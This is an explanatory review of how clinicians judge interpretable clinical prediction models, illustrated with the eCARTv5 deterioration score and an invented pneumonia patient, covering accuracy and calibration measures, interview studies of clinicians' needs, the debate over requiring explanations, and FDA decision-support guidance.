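# What clinicians need from interpretable prediction models, and whether evidence from patient cohorts makes predictions credible

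## Clinical prediction models and the kinds of explanation they can give

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as death, relapse or transfer to intensive care. The simplest models are point scores that a nurse can add up at the bedside. Others use the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and notes, and combine dozens of entries in ways that nobody can follow by eye. Clinicians must decide how much to believe the estimate, often within minutes. Developers provide explanations to help with that decision, but different kinds of explanation are evidence of quite different things.

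### From a patient's record to a risk

Mrs. Novak, an invented patient, is 71 and has spent a day and a half on a general ward with pneumonia. Much of her record consists of unevenly sampled time series. A nurse enters her vital signs every four hours. The laboratory reports her blood urea nitrogen (BUN, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly) each morning. A doctor ordered a lactate test on admission, and nobody has repeated it. The record also contains diagnosis codes, drug orders and free-text notes. Over the past twelve hours, her respiratory rate has risen from 18 to 28 breaths a minute, her systolic blood pressure has dropped from 128 to 102, and her heart rate has reached 108. She now breathes 35% oxygen through a mask, compared with 21% in room air.

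eCARTv5 is a real model for patients like Mrs. Novak, built to predict clinical deterioration, meaning death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) describes the work of Churpek, Carey and colleagues, who built the model and whose affiliations include AgileMD, the company that markets it. The model has 97 input features, including age, vital signs, laboratory values, nursing assessments and the time of day. Some features are single readings and others summarise a series. The most important feature in the finished model is the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours, followed by the delivered oxygen percentage, the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours and the heart rate. Mrs. Novak's values are 28, 35%, 102 and 108.

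When a measurement has no new value, the software uses the last one. It treats an impossible entry, such as a heart rate of 1080, as missing. It stops using lactate and blood gas results after 24 hours, because they change fast and because clinicians tend to order them only for patients who are already getting worse. Mrs. Novak's lactate is therefore no longer included, although her doctor can still see it in the chart. The software runs the remaining values through a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds their outputs to calculate her risk.

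The on-screen display is simpler. According to AgileMD's summary for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reproduced by Innolitics, it shows a score from 0 to 100, the odds of deterioration in the next 24 hours, and a colour between yellow and red. By default, a score of 93 counts as moderate risk and 97 as high risk. Suppose Mrs. Novak scores 98, which counts as high risk.

That number is a position on a scale based on specificity, not a 98% risk. A score of 97 means that roughly 97% of the scores not followed by deterioration were lower. When Churpek and colleagues tested the model on past admissions, 14.2% of scores at or above 97 were followed by death or transfer to intensive care within a day, compared with 1.3% of all scores. A patient in Mrs. Novak's range therefore has about a one-in-seven risk of either outcome. That is about eleven times the average, but she will still probably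 not deteriorate.

### Whether the number is right

Developers fit a model to training data from past patients whose outcomes they know. Good results on those patients mean little, because a flexible model can memorise them, so the developers also need test data that played no part in the fitting. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to get test data in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Internal validation uses patients from the same population, for example by setting aside part of the dataset. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting, and is the harder test. For example, Churpek and colleagues trained eCARTv5 on 901,491 admissions in Illinois and then tested it at 21 hospitals in four other states.

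The main result reported for eCARTv5 was its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 reached 0.834 overall, but 0.872 in one health system and 0.807 in another, which suggests that a model's accuracy can depend on where it is used.

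A second measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). The curve plots precision against recall for every possible cut-off. Precision is the share of high-risk flags that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. With the cut-off at 93, eCARTv5 had a recall of 51.8% and a precision of 9.0%. Moving the cut-off to 97 raised precision to 14.2% and cut recall to 38.6%. These percentages count scores rather than patients, and one patient may have dozens of scores.

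Researchers disagree about how much weight the AUC-PR deserves. *CohortNet* (Cai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that groups patients by patterns of features, and uses the AUC-PR as its main measure on the grounds that it is the most informative one when outcomes are rare. Van Calster and colleagues object that it has no clear interpretation, leaves out the patients whom the model correctly calls low-risk, and depends on how common the outcome is. The ward figures illustrate the last point. If deterioration followed 13% of scores instead of 1.3%, a model with the recall and false-alarm rate that eCARTv5 has at 93 would have a precision of about 53%, without being any better at telling patients apart. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues from theory that the AUC-PR is not generally superior for rare outcomes,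 and that it can unduly reward improvements in subgroups where the outcome is more frequent. Comparing AUC-PR values is still somewhat useful when models are tested on the same patients, but of very little use when the values come from different hospitals' data.

Neither measure shows whether a risk of 15% means 15%. That is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: among patients with a predicted risk of 15%, about 15 in 100 should have the outcome. A model can rank well and be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian tumours which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a new group of women, while 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would have changed neither the AUROC nor the AUC-PR. In the prospective test of eCARTv5, predicted and observed rates agreed closely at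 low scores, but at high scores the model underestimated the risk, and high scores are the ones that set off alarms. (CohortNet has an internal quantity called a "calibration score", an adjustment that it adds to a prediction. It has nothing to do with calibration in this sense.)

Few researchers can obtain records on the scale that Churpek and colleagues did, and CohortNet, like many other models, uses public data from intensive care. MIMIC holds de-identified records from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes its newer release. eICU pools intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States. Cai and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test, which is internal validation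 in Van Calster's terms.

### The kinds of explanation

Some models are interpretable by design, meaning they need no separate explanation. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), for example, assigns points to each vital sign according to how abnormal it is, so a nurse can see at once where Mrs. Novak's points came from. eCARTv5 is not interpretable by design, and Churpek and colleagues list this among its limitations. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, a second calculation run after training that describes how the model behaves.

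A hospital that gives up transparency in a prediction model does not always gain accuracy. In the eCARTv5 study it did, with an AUROC of 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for NEWS, a more transparent score. But *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that NEWS did better than two of the three AI-based scores, and only eCART did better than NEWS.

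The table gives an invented example of each kind of explanation for Mrs. Novak's high score.

| Kind of explanation | What the clinician might read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Respiratory rate added 5 percentage points to her risk, delivered oxygen 4 and systolic pressure 2; temperature took away 1. |
| Rule | If respiratory rate is above 24, delivered oxygen above 30% and heart rate above 100, the model's output is "high risk", almost whatever the other values. |
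| Counterfactual | With a respiratory rate of 20 and no extra oxygen, her score would have been below the high-risk threshold. |
| Similar patient | A 69-year-old man with pneumonia and closely matching readings went to intensive care eleven hours later. |
| Cluster | She falls in group 7 of 12, where 13% of patients deteriorated within a day. |
| Cohort | Of 640 past patients with respiratory rate above 24, BUN above 30 and systolic pressure below 105, 96 (15%) deteriorated within a day. |

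Attributions, rules and counterfactuals describe the model. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, generated all three for a neural network that predicts deterioration on the ward. For the attributions, they compared a patient's values with a baseline, the median of 100 training cases, and scored each value by how much it moved the prediction away from the baseline's. For the counterfactuals, an algorithm looked for the smallest set of features that, when replaced with another patient's readings, brought the predicted risk below the 95th percentile. For the rules, it looked for conditions that kept the prediction above that threshold even when other values changed.

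None of these procedures uses information about what happened to any patient. The counterfactual is the easiest to misread because it looks like advice. For example, a sedative could kill Mrs. Novak, even though it would slow her breathing and might well lower her score.

Explanations based on similar patients, clusters or cohorts all use the recorded outcomes of other patients, but they select those patients differently. Patient similarity is a number that measures how alike two patients are. It is computed from their features or from a representation, which is the list of numbers a neural network uses to encode a patient. A cluster is a group that an algorithm forms from patients who are close together on such a measure. It has no stated rule of membership, so Mrs. Novak's doctor cannot check whether she belongs in group 7 or say what its members have in common. A cohort is defined by a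 stated rule, which anyone with access to the records can apply to count the patients and look up their outcomes.

The rule that defines a cohort can look exactly like a rule explanation, but they describe different things. A rule explanation gives conditions under which the model's output stays high, and it can describe the model correctly even if the model is wrong. A cohort's rule picks out a group of real patients, and the share of them who deteriorated would be the same if the model did not exist.

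### Credibility, accuracy and reliance

Accuracy is a property of the model, and researchers can measure it without clinicians by comparing predictions with outcomes. Credibility is a clinician's perception of how believable the output is, and it can be higher or lower than the model deserves. Appropriate reliance is a behaviour in which the clinician follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

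Studies of explanations often measure only users' perceptions. Brown and colleagues surveyed 39 nurses and physicians, who reported more trust in the model after seeing explanations of any of the three types. But all five cases were patients whom both the model and an expert judged to be at high risk. The participants never saw a wrong prediction, so we cannot tell from this study whether the explanations would have helped them reject one.

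An explanation can make a prediction more believable without making it more accurate. About 86 of every 100 eCARTv5 scores at or above 97 are not followed by a death or a transfer within a day, in some cases presumably because staff intervened. Software can list the abnormal readings behind those 86 scores as easily as it can for the other 14.

False reassurance is probably the greater danger. According to the FDA summary, eCARTv5 uses readings from a monitor only after a health professional confirms them. Suppose Mrs. Novak's nurse is busy and has not confirmed the latest set. The score still reflects the readings from four hours ago, and an attribution would accurately show that her respiratory rate contributed almost nothing to it. A doctor who was uneasy about how she looked might take this as a reason not to move her. Brown and colleagues urge caution, citing earlier studies in which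 explanations led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong.

In one sentence about competing methods, Cai and colleagues touch on whether evidence from patient cohorts makes predictions credible. Some of those methods form their groups from a small number of patients, such as a batch (the records a neural network processes at one time in training). They write that such groups are "not credible enough to convince clinicians". They cite the methods they criticise, but no study of clinicians.

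The claim that a prediction is not credible when it is based on few patients is partly about clinicians and partly about statistics. The first part is that doctors and nurses will disbelieve such a prediction, which an experiment could test by showing them the same prediction with either 20 or 2,000 patients behind it. The second is that outcomes in a small group are a poor guide to the next patient's risk, which can be tested with patient records alone. Either part could be true without the other. A doctor may be convinced by a single memorable case, though it is nearly worthless as an estimate of risk, and unconvinced by a cohort of 12,000 because nobody in it seems much like the patient being treated.

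## What clinicians ask to see before they rely on a prediction

Cai and colleagues had no evidence from clinicians for their remark about small groups, but other researchers have asked clinicians what they want from a prediction model, mostly in interview studies of five to twenty people. These studies are too small to show how common an opinion is, but they can show what kinds of information clinicians look for, and whether that includes the number of patients a prediction is based on.

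### Early interviews in acute care

An early study of this kind came from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six clinicians from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half had finished their residency and half were still in training. The interviewers gave each clinician an awkward case. Intensive care clinicians considered an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient whose doctor had not suspected one. Emergency clinicians considered a patient who looked well but had a high risk score.

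The clinicians wanted to know which variables had produced the result, so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decision to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked. They would accept a model with known weaknesses if they understood why it did badly. All ten expected to learn from experience with their own patients when the tool worked and when it did not. Those in intensive care wanted to see the change in the patient's condition that had led to the prediction. Some accurate explanations were of no use to them, such as one that highlights a patient's age when staff would do the same thing at any age.

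The interviewers also asked about similar patients. The clinicians thought these could help with diagnosis, but not in intensive care or the emergency department, where there is too little time. They also pointed out that patients can reach the same outcome by very different courses, or follow similar courses to different outcomes. Some were still curious about how similar patients had been treated and how that had turned out. These answers count against using other patients' outcomes to support urgent predictions, but the interviewers asked about examples of similar patients rather than counts from a group, and everyone interviewed already knew something about machine learning in medicine.

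### Reasons that make clinical sense

More recent studies confirm that clinicians want to see the variables, but also show some unease about the usual way of presenting them. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in fields including general practice, oncology, radiology, obstetrics and surgery, and used a toy example to show them feature attributions, a counterfactual and a model made of weighted rules. Most preferred the attributions, which they could take in at a glance. But one asked "is it really then that simple?", and another found such scores almost "not believable" for complex decisions. The rules seemed closer to medical reasoning, though two participants thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

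One objection to the counterfactual was that it draws attention away from the patient and towards somebody else, without a clear reason for choosing that person over the many other patients. The same objection could be raised about any single similar patient that a computer retrieves. A cohort avoids part of the problem because it includes everyone who meets the rule, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

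Clinicians use the variables behind a prediction mainly to check it. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff who had tried prototypes or working systems. They found this use in nine of the studies. For example, dietitians using a malnutrition score looked at the contributing factors when they doubted the score. In several studies, staff were more willing to accept explanations that fitted what they already knew. One participant said that if a system kept pointing to an unfamiliar biomarker, it would be hard to tell whether the system was producing "utter nonsense" or had found something clinicians had missed.

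*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the reasons given for an alert conflict. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, none of whom had used AI-based decision support at work. The participants saw screens from a tool that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system. Two attribution methods each listed three main factors behind the same alert. For one patient, the first method gave most weight to the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the second did not list it. For another, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

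The conflict did not trouble the participants much, as long as the alert was right. They regarded an alert as a reason to go and examine the patient, and three of them said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Even so, 12 of the 14 talked about trusting a tool more when it matched their own thinking. (The counts in this study are of people who raised a topic, so they are not votes.)

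The participants saw only correct predictions, as in the study by Brown and colleagues, though here the researchers chose this deliberately. A clinician who ignores a bad explanation loses little if the alert is correct, but if the alert is false, an odd explanation might be the only sign on the screen that something is wrong.

### Evidence about the model

Clinicians also ask for evidence about the model in general, separate from the patient they are treating. About half of the Dutch interviewees brought up the training and testing data, the sample size and the validation method, although Röber and colleagues had not asked about these. Nine of the 14 Australians talked about evidence and clinical usefulness. One doctor would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed the clinicians in a similar hospital with similar electronic records.

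One clinician wanted an equivalent of the phases of a drug trial, according to *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a European interview study, calls for standard documentation similar to the leaflet in a box of tablets. For *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (2025), Nittas, Ormond and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, mostly academics, about using machine learning to match cancer treatments to the molecular features of tumours. The experts thought that evidence meeting the standard required for other medical procedures would increase trust. They also noted that patient groups are smaller and data scarcer for rare molecular changes.

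This is the closest the interviews come to the claim about small groups, but the connection is weak. When clinicians are reported asking about numbers, they ask about the whole sample rather than how many past patients a particular output is based on. The two numbers can be very different, since a model trained on 900,000 admissions may have learned from only a few dozen patients with a given combination of problems. Clinicians might well care about the smaller number if they saw it, but so far the interviews give no direct evidence that they do.

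Clinicians might also misinterpret accuracy figures. One AI expert told Mingels and colleagues that doctors know a higher AUROC is better and that 0.5 is random, but that most probably assume the figure applies equally to all patients. This is only one person's impression, but the mistake would matter because even the average accuracy of eCARTv5 differed considerably between health systems.

Some clinicians would rather leave the checking to others. Three of the eight whom Röber and colleagues asked about trust said they automatically trust a device once it has been tested, certified and approved, as they do laboratory equipment. A senior clinician in Toronto likewise assumed "that somebody had already figured it out" if something was on a computer. But one of the Dutch interviewees distinguished trust from responsibility: a doctor can trust a device and still feel uncomfortable about answering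 for a decision the doctor didn't come up with.

### Uncertainty and missing information

At a Danish clinic that offers psychological treatment over the internet, psychologists screen applicants before interviewing them. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) recruited five of the nine people on the screening team to try a model on four invented patients while thinking aloud. The model uses questionnaire answers and some personal details to give a probability for each of four treatments, which are for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia.

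For each treatment, the screen showed a violin plot, a blob whose position gave the probability and whose spread gave the uncertainty. To calculate the spread, the software ran the network 100 times, randomly switching off about 5% of it each time, and plotted the results. The psychologists kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the plots sensibly. One said that if the blobs overlapped too much, the team would have to review the case. A questionnaire about terminology would have underestimated their understanding. The plots show only how much the answer varies between runs, and a network can give nearly the same wrong answer 100 times.

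All five psychologists thought it a serious limitation that the model did not use what applicants had written in their own words. One explained that an applicant's scores can look like clear-cut depression while the text shows that the person is applying for the wrong thing. They also wanted to be sure that the system took account of suicide risk. They were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but one objected on ethical grounds to letting it turn anyone away, and another would not trust it to make a diagnosis.

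Nine of the 14 intensive care clinicians in Australia also said they wanted to see the patient's history and other illnesses alongside vital signs. A model cannot include every missing item, but telling the clinician which items are missing is much easier, and the Toronto interviews suggest that it would help.

### What to do next

In eight of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, clinicians wanted information they could act on. One participant complained that nobody can do anything about a history of hypertension and asked for "modifiable things" instead. Ten of the 14 Australians wanted actionable data, such as trends in vital signs. A nurse among them saw little value in learning that a long stay raises the risk of complications, because everyone already knows that.

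This request is reasonable but risky, because a variable can raise a prediction without causing the outcome. Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of the models in their review were not designed to show what to change. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), the original report on the Dutch interviews, describes how researchers took a tool for estimating the risk of cancer recurrence and applied it to decisions about primary therapy. One Australian doctor sensibly trusted such a system to list the patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

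Clinicians also want the answer quickly. Half of the Australians asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. Four of the reviewed studies reported trouble with SHAP, a common method for computing feature attributions, and one participant said, "I am not a mathematician".

### Where clinicians disagree

Nurses and physicians do not always want the same amount of detail. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026) compared their reactions to a display with two levels. The nurses preferred simple items, such as the certainty of the output and a warning about outliers, and asked for less detail. The physicians were satisfied with both levels. In Brown and colleagues' study of ward predictions, 18 of the 39 nurses and physicians wanted several types of explanation together.

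The evidence for the common belief that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do is weaker than it seems, because much of it consists of experienced clinicians describing their younger colleagues. Only two of the 14 Australians linked the need for explanations to experience, and only three were junior. One junior doctor in Toronto did say that an unexplained number would carry less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear. But participants in several of the reviewed studies also feared that novices would follow recommendations without thinking, so the people who most want explanations may also be the most likely to be misled by them.

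Six of the Australians said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the case is. One nurse contrasted assigning a bed with telling pneumonia apart from chronic lung disease.

Others would give up explanations for accuracy. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), an interview study about computer interpretation of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), most clinicians did not need to know how an algorithm reached its result if its accuracy was high. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because there was already too much to deal with. Six of the Australians also trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Relying on accuracy alone makes sense when a warning only prompts a nurse to look at a patient, but less sense when a prediction guides a treatment that is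 hard to reverse. eCARTv5, with its many false alarms, might also not be accurate enough for these clinicians.

Clinicians also disagree about whether a model should tell them anything new. Participants in several studies trusted models that agreed with them, but some interviewees in the study by Mingels and colleagues saw little value in a system that repeats a clinician's reasoning with the same variables. A developer cannot fully satisfy both groups.

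Clinicians' opinions vary even when they compare a fixed set of explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) found that most of the 15 German cardiovascular professionals they studied preferred attributions, but concluded that no single method met all the professionals' needs. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), no pair of clinicians reached even moderate agreement in their ratings.

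### Needs that can be tested

The interviews support seven requirements, some better than others. Each one can be checked with clinicians or data.

1. The display names the variables behind this prediction in terms that clinicians can compare with what they know (Tonekaboni and colleagues; nine studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues). To test it, include some predictions that depend on an absurd variable and count how many clinicians notice.
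2. Clinicians can find out how many patients the model learned from, how the developers selected them and where they validated the model (Röber and colleagues). Ask users whether the data cover patients like theirs.
3. Accuracy and uncertainty appear in familiar terms (Kelly and colleagues; six participants in Rahman and colleagues). Ask how many of 100 patients with a given score will deteriorate. For Mrs. Novak's score of 98, about 14 is right and 98 is a dangerous mistake.
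4. A warning appears when the patient is unlike those in the training data. The support is thinner here: nurses liked an outlier warning in the ventilation study, and participants in several studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues worried about unusual patients. Check whether the model really is less accurate when the warning is on.
5. The display shows what the model did not use (Kelly and colleagues; Tonekaboni and colleagues). Ask clinicians which parts of the chart went into the score.
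6. The output has a clear link to a next step, within the model's intended use (eight studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues; ten participants in Rahman and colleagues). Ask clinicians what they would do, and have experts judge whether the prediction justifies it.
7. The first screen is brief, and more detail is optional (Rahman and colleagues; Haas and colleagues). Time people during real work, including a night shift.

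A cohort could meet some of these needs. In the invented example, Mrs. Novak's doctor sees a plain count, "96 of 640 patients", and a rule that shows which variables define the group. The cohort does not show what the model left out, and in an emergency the doctor may not have time to consider who the 640 patients were.

### The limits of asking

People may ask for whatever confirms their view. One of the Danish psychologists admitted to trusting the model more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both of them could be wrong. Agreement was especially weak evidence here because the developers had trained the model on treatments chosen by psychologists at the same clinic, so it could reproduce the clinic's habits, good or bad. Röber and colleagues warn that a simple explanation can strengthen confirmation bias when it matches what the user expects. This is a problem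 for the first need on the list, because a prediction can be wrong even when its variables are sensible.

Clinicians also discover some needs only when they try a prototype. One of the invented Danish patients had low scores on every questionnaire but had reported having a phobia. Several psychologists overlooked that answer until the model's output drew their attention to it. They would probably not have asked for this help at a planning meeting, because they did not know they would miss the answer. While using the prototype, one psychologist also noticed that a bar chart could mislead because the questionnaires it showed had different maximum scores.

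In a more worrying example from the review by Van Dort and colleagues, physicians trying a chest X-ray tool assumed that the vital signs and laboratory values on the screen had contributed to the X-ray severity score, but the score did not use them. Physicians cannot report this kind of misunderstanding in an interview because they do not know they have it.

Users sometimes devise their own tests. One clinician in the Dutch interviews would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the output changed. This could help a user understand the model, but the new prediction is for a hypothetical patient, and nobody has checked whether it is more accurate for the real one.

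Clinicians' enthusiasm before they use an algorithm is not a reliable guide to how they will feel afterwards. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), their average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5 after they had tried one. Interviews may also attract clinicians who are particularly interested in the subject. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited to the study that Mingels and colleagues reanalysed took part, and eight of those who declined said they had no time. A short explanation probably matters most to clinicians who are that busy.

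## Whether explanation is required, by argument and by law

Many clinicians want explanations, but that does not settle whether a hospital may use a model that offers none. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on this question and found neither agreement nor a trend towards it. They count a system as explainable if the people involved in a patient's care can understand why it produced its output. They conclude that nobody has shown explainability to be necessary, provided that a clinician still makes the decision.

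### Reasons to require an explanation

The standard example of an error that an explanation could reveal comes from a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Asthmatic patients had done well in the training data because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. The philosopher Alex John London, a leading opponent of mandatory explanation, replies that the model was predicting deaths under usual care, and that with data on treatment even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is. This explains the error, but someone still has to notice it, and a developer who reads through the whole model is more likely to do that than a doctor looking at one patient's explanation. Blackman and Veerapen also cite evidence that clinicians have trouble telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

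A second reason to require explanation is accountability. Doctors answer for their decisions even when software has informed them, and supporters of explanation think this is unfair if doctors cannot check the software's predictions. If a patient is harmed after a doctor follows an opaque prediction, the doctor can defend the decision only by citing the model's general record. Opponents reply that courts judge whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, and that doctors already rely on MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work.

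Blackman and Veerapen reject the comparison of opaque models with scanners, because the radiologists who read the images understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque models with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors weigh them and sometimes set them aside. This comparison is only partly convincing. A guideline states which patients it covers, so a doctor can see when it does not fit. With an opaque score, a doctor cannot see this unless the developers disclose the inputs and the population.

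Explanations may also help when a doctor disagrees with a model's prediction, because they can point to something the doctor can check. Suppose Mrs. Novak's doctor thinks she is recovering, but her score is 98. The model's past results cannot show whether the doctor or the score is right about her. If the screen shows that a respiratory rate of 28 raised the score most, the doctor can count her breaths again, and may find that somebody typed 28 instead of 18. The explanation helps much less if the readings are correct and the disagreement is about what they mean.

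Informed consent is probably the weakest reason to require explanation. Patients consent to treatment on the basis of its risks and benefits, and doctors have never had to explain every mechanism. By one estimate that Blackman and Veerapen cite, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They add that a doctor with other grounds for a treatment can explain those to the patient, and that a doctor without any could not assess the model's explanation anyway. The second claim is too strong, because a doctor with no opinion about the best drug could still see that the model had relied on a diagnosis the patient does not have.

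All these arguments are stronger when no clinician makes the decision. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against fully autonomous black-box models compelling, partly because patients need to be able to challenge decisions such as who gets a scarce bed. They complain that much of the literature treats every black-box model as fully autonomous.

### Reasons to rely on testing instead

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) made the best-known case against relying on explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults and describe a model's general behaviour. But they argue that current methods cannot justify an individual prediction to a doctor or patient, because the explanation may be wrong and the user has to guess what it means. For example,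 a heat map may highlight part of a chest X-ray without showing what the model found there. They recommend focusing on rigorous validation instead.

Doctors already prescribe many drugs, including paracetamol, metformin and lithium, because trials and experience show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Doctors once gave certain drugs after heart attacks to prevent abnormal heart rhythms, but the drugs turned out to increase deaths from abnormal rhythms.

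The best reply is that a drug tested in one place is more likely to work in another than a model is. One of the publications in the review describes a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed ophthalmologists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen respond that the remedy is openness about the training data and the testing, since a wrong prediction can come with a sensible explanation. They are right about this example, because explaining the model's predictions would not have improved the lighting. But the case also shows that a hospital needs to test a model on its own patients, even if the model has been validated elsewhere.

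Validation is also limited because it describes averages. The outcomes of a patient cohort are more specific than an accuracy figure for a whole hospital, and they are closer than a feature attribution to the kind of evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues want. But they do not show how often the model was right.

### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) rejects both positions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and recommends models that are interpretable by design. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the original. She concludes that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and that the user cannot tell which. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist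 of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it. This is true but proves little, because the two may be equally good and no hospital has access to the best possible model. Developers have to find a good model with limited data, and restricting its form can keep them from fitting noise.

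Rudin's claim has to be tested task by task. eCARTv5 outperformed NEWS on the wards, but that does not refute the claim, because developers could fit a better interpretable model than NEWS to the same records. An opaque model like eCARTv5 would be hard to justify if that interpretable model performed as well, but transparency would do little to make up for missing many more deteriorating patients.

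### When the FDA treats decision support as a device

US law does not oblige developers to explain predictions, but it gives them a reason to. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's non-binding guidance on who qualifies. The software must meet all four criteria:

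1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous glucose trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional, and does not give a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

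Software that fails any of these is generally a device, and may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale. An opaque model can still reach hospitals by that route, so in effect a developer can either give clinicians enough information to judge the software's recommendations or accept FDA oversight.

The first option is not available for urgent decisions, because software for time-critical decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanations are. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else. In an example close to Mrs. Novak's case, the agency says that software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration is a device and meets none of the four criteria.

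The FDA issued the latest version of its guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software outside device regulation could offer only a list of treatment recommendations. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

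The agency applies this policy to some risk scores. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, give the example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not oversee this software, but would do so if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

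The revision also moved the test for urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that this makes little practical difference, and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

### A cohort display under the fourth criterion

Urgency alone would make a display of Mrs. Novak's risk fail on the ward. Suppose instead that she has recovered and is seeing her family doctor. She smokes, and her systolic pressure is 155. A hypothetical program estimates that her risk of a heart attack or stroke within five years is 22%, and displays the message "Of 850 past patients aged 65 to 75 who smoked and had a systolic pressure above 150, 204 (24%) had one of these events within five years."

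This is similar to the risk score that the FDA would not regulate, so the result depends mainly on the fourth criterion. The table compares the display with what the agency recommends showing on the screen or in the labelling.

| FDA recommendation | What the display provides |
|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patient population | Nothing beyond what the doctor can guess |
| Required inputs, their relevance and quality | Age, smoking and blood pressure, but perhaps not every input to the model |
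| Plain description of how the software reaches its result | Nothing |
| Data described well enough to judge whether they represent the doctor's patients | The number of patients and the rule, but not the hospitals, sex or ethnicity |
| Results of validation, including groups in which performance is poor or untested | Nothing; the 204 events show what happened to the cohort, not how accurate the model is |
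| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | Her match to the rule, but no warning about missing data |

The display would probably not satisfy the criterion by itself, but a developer could add most of the missing information in a label. The FDA does not object to comparisons with other patients. In one of its examples of acceptable software, a program for chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily steps with those of people of similar age, disease severity and demographics. The program also lists limitations, such as days without data.

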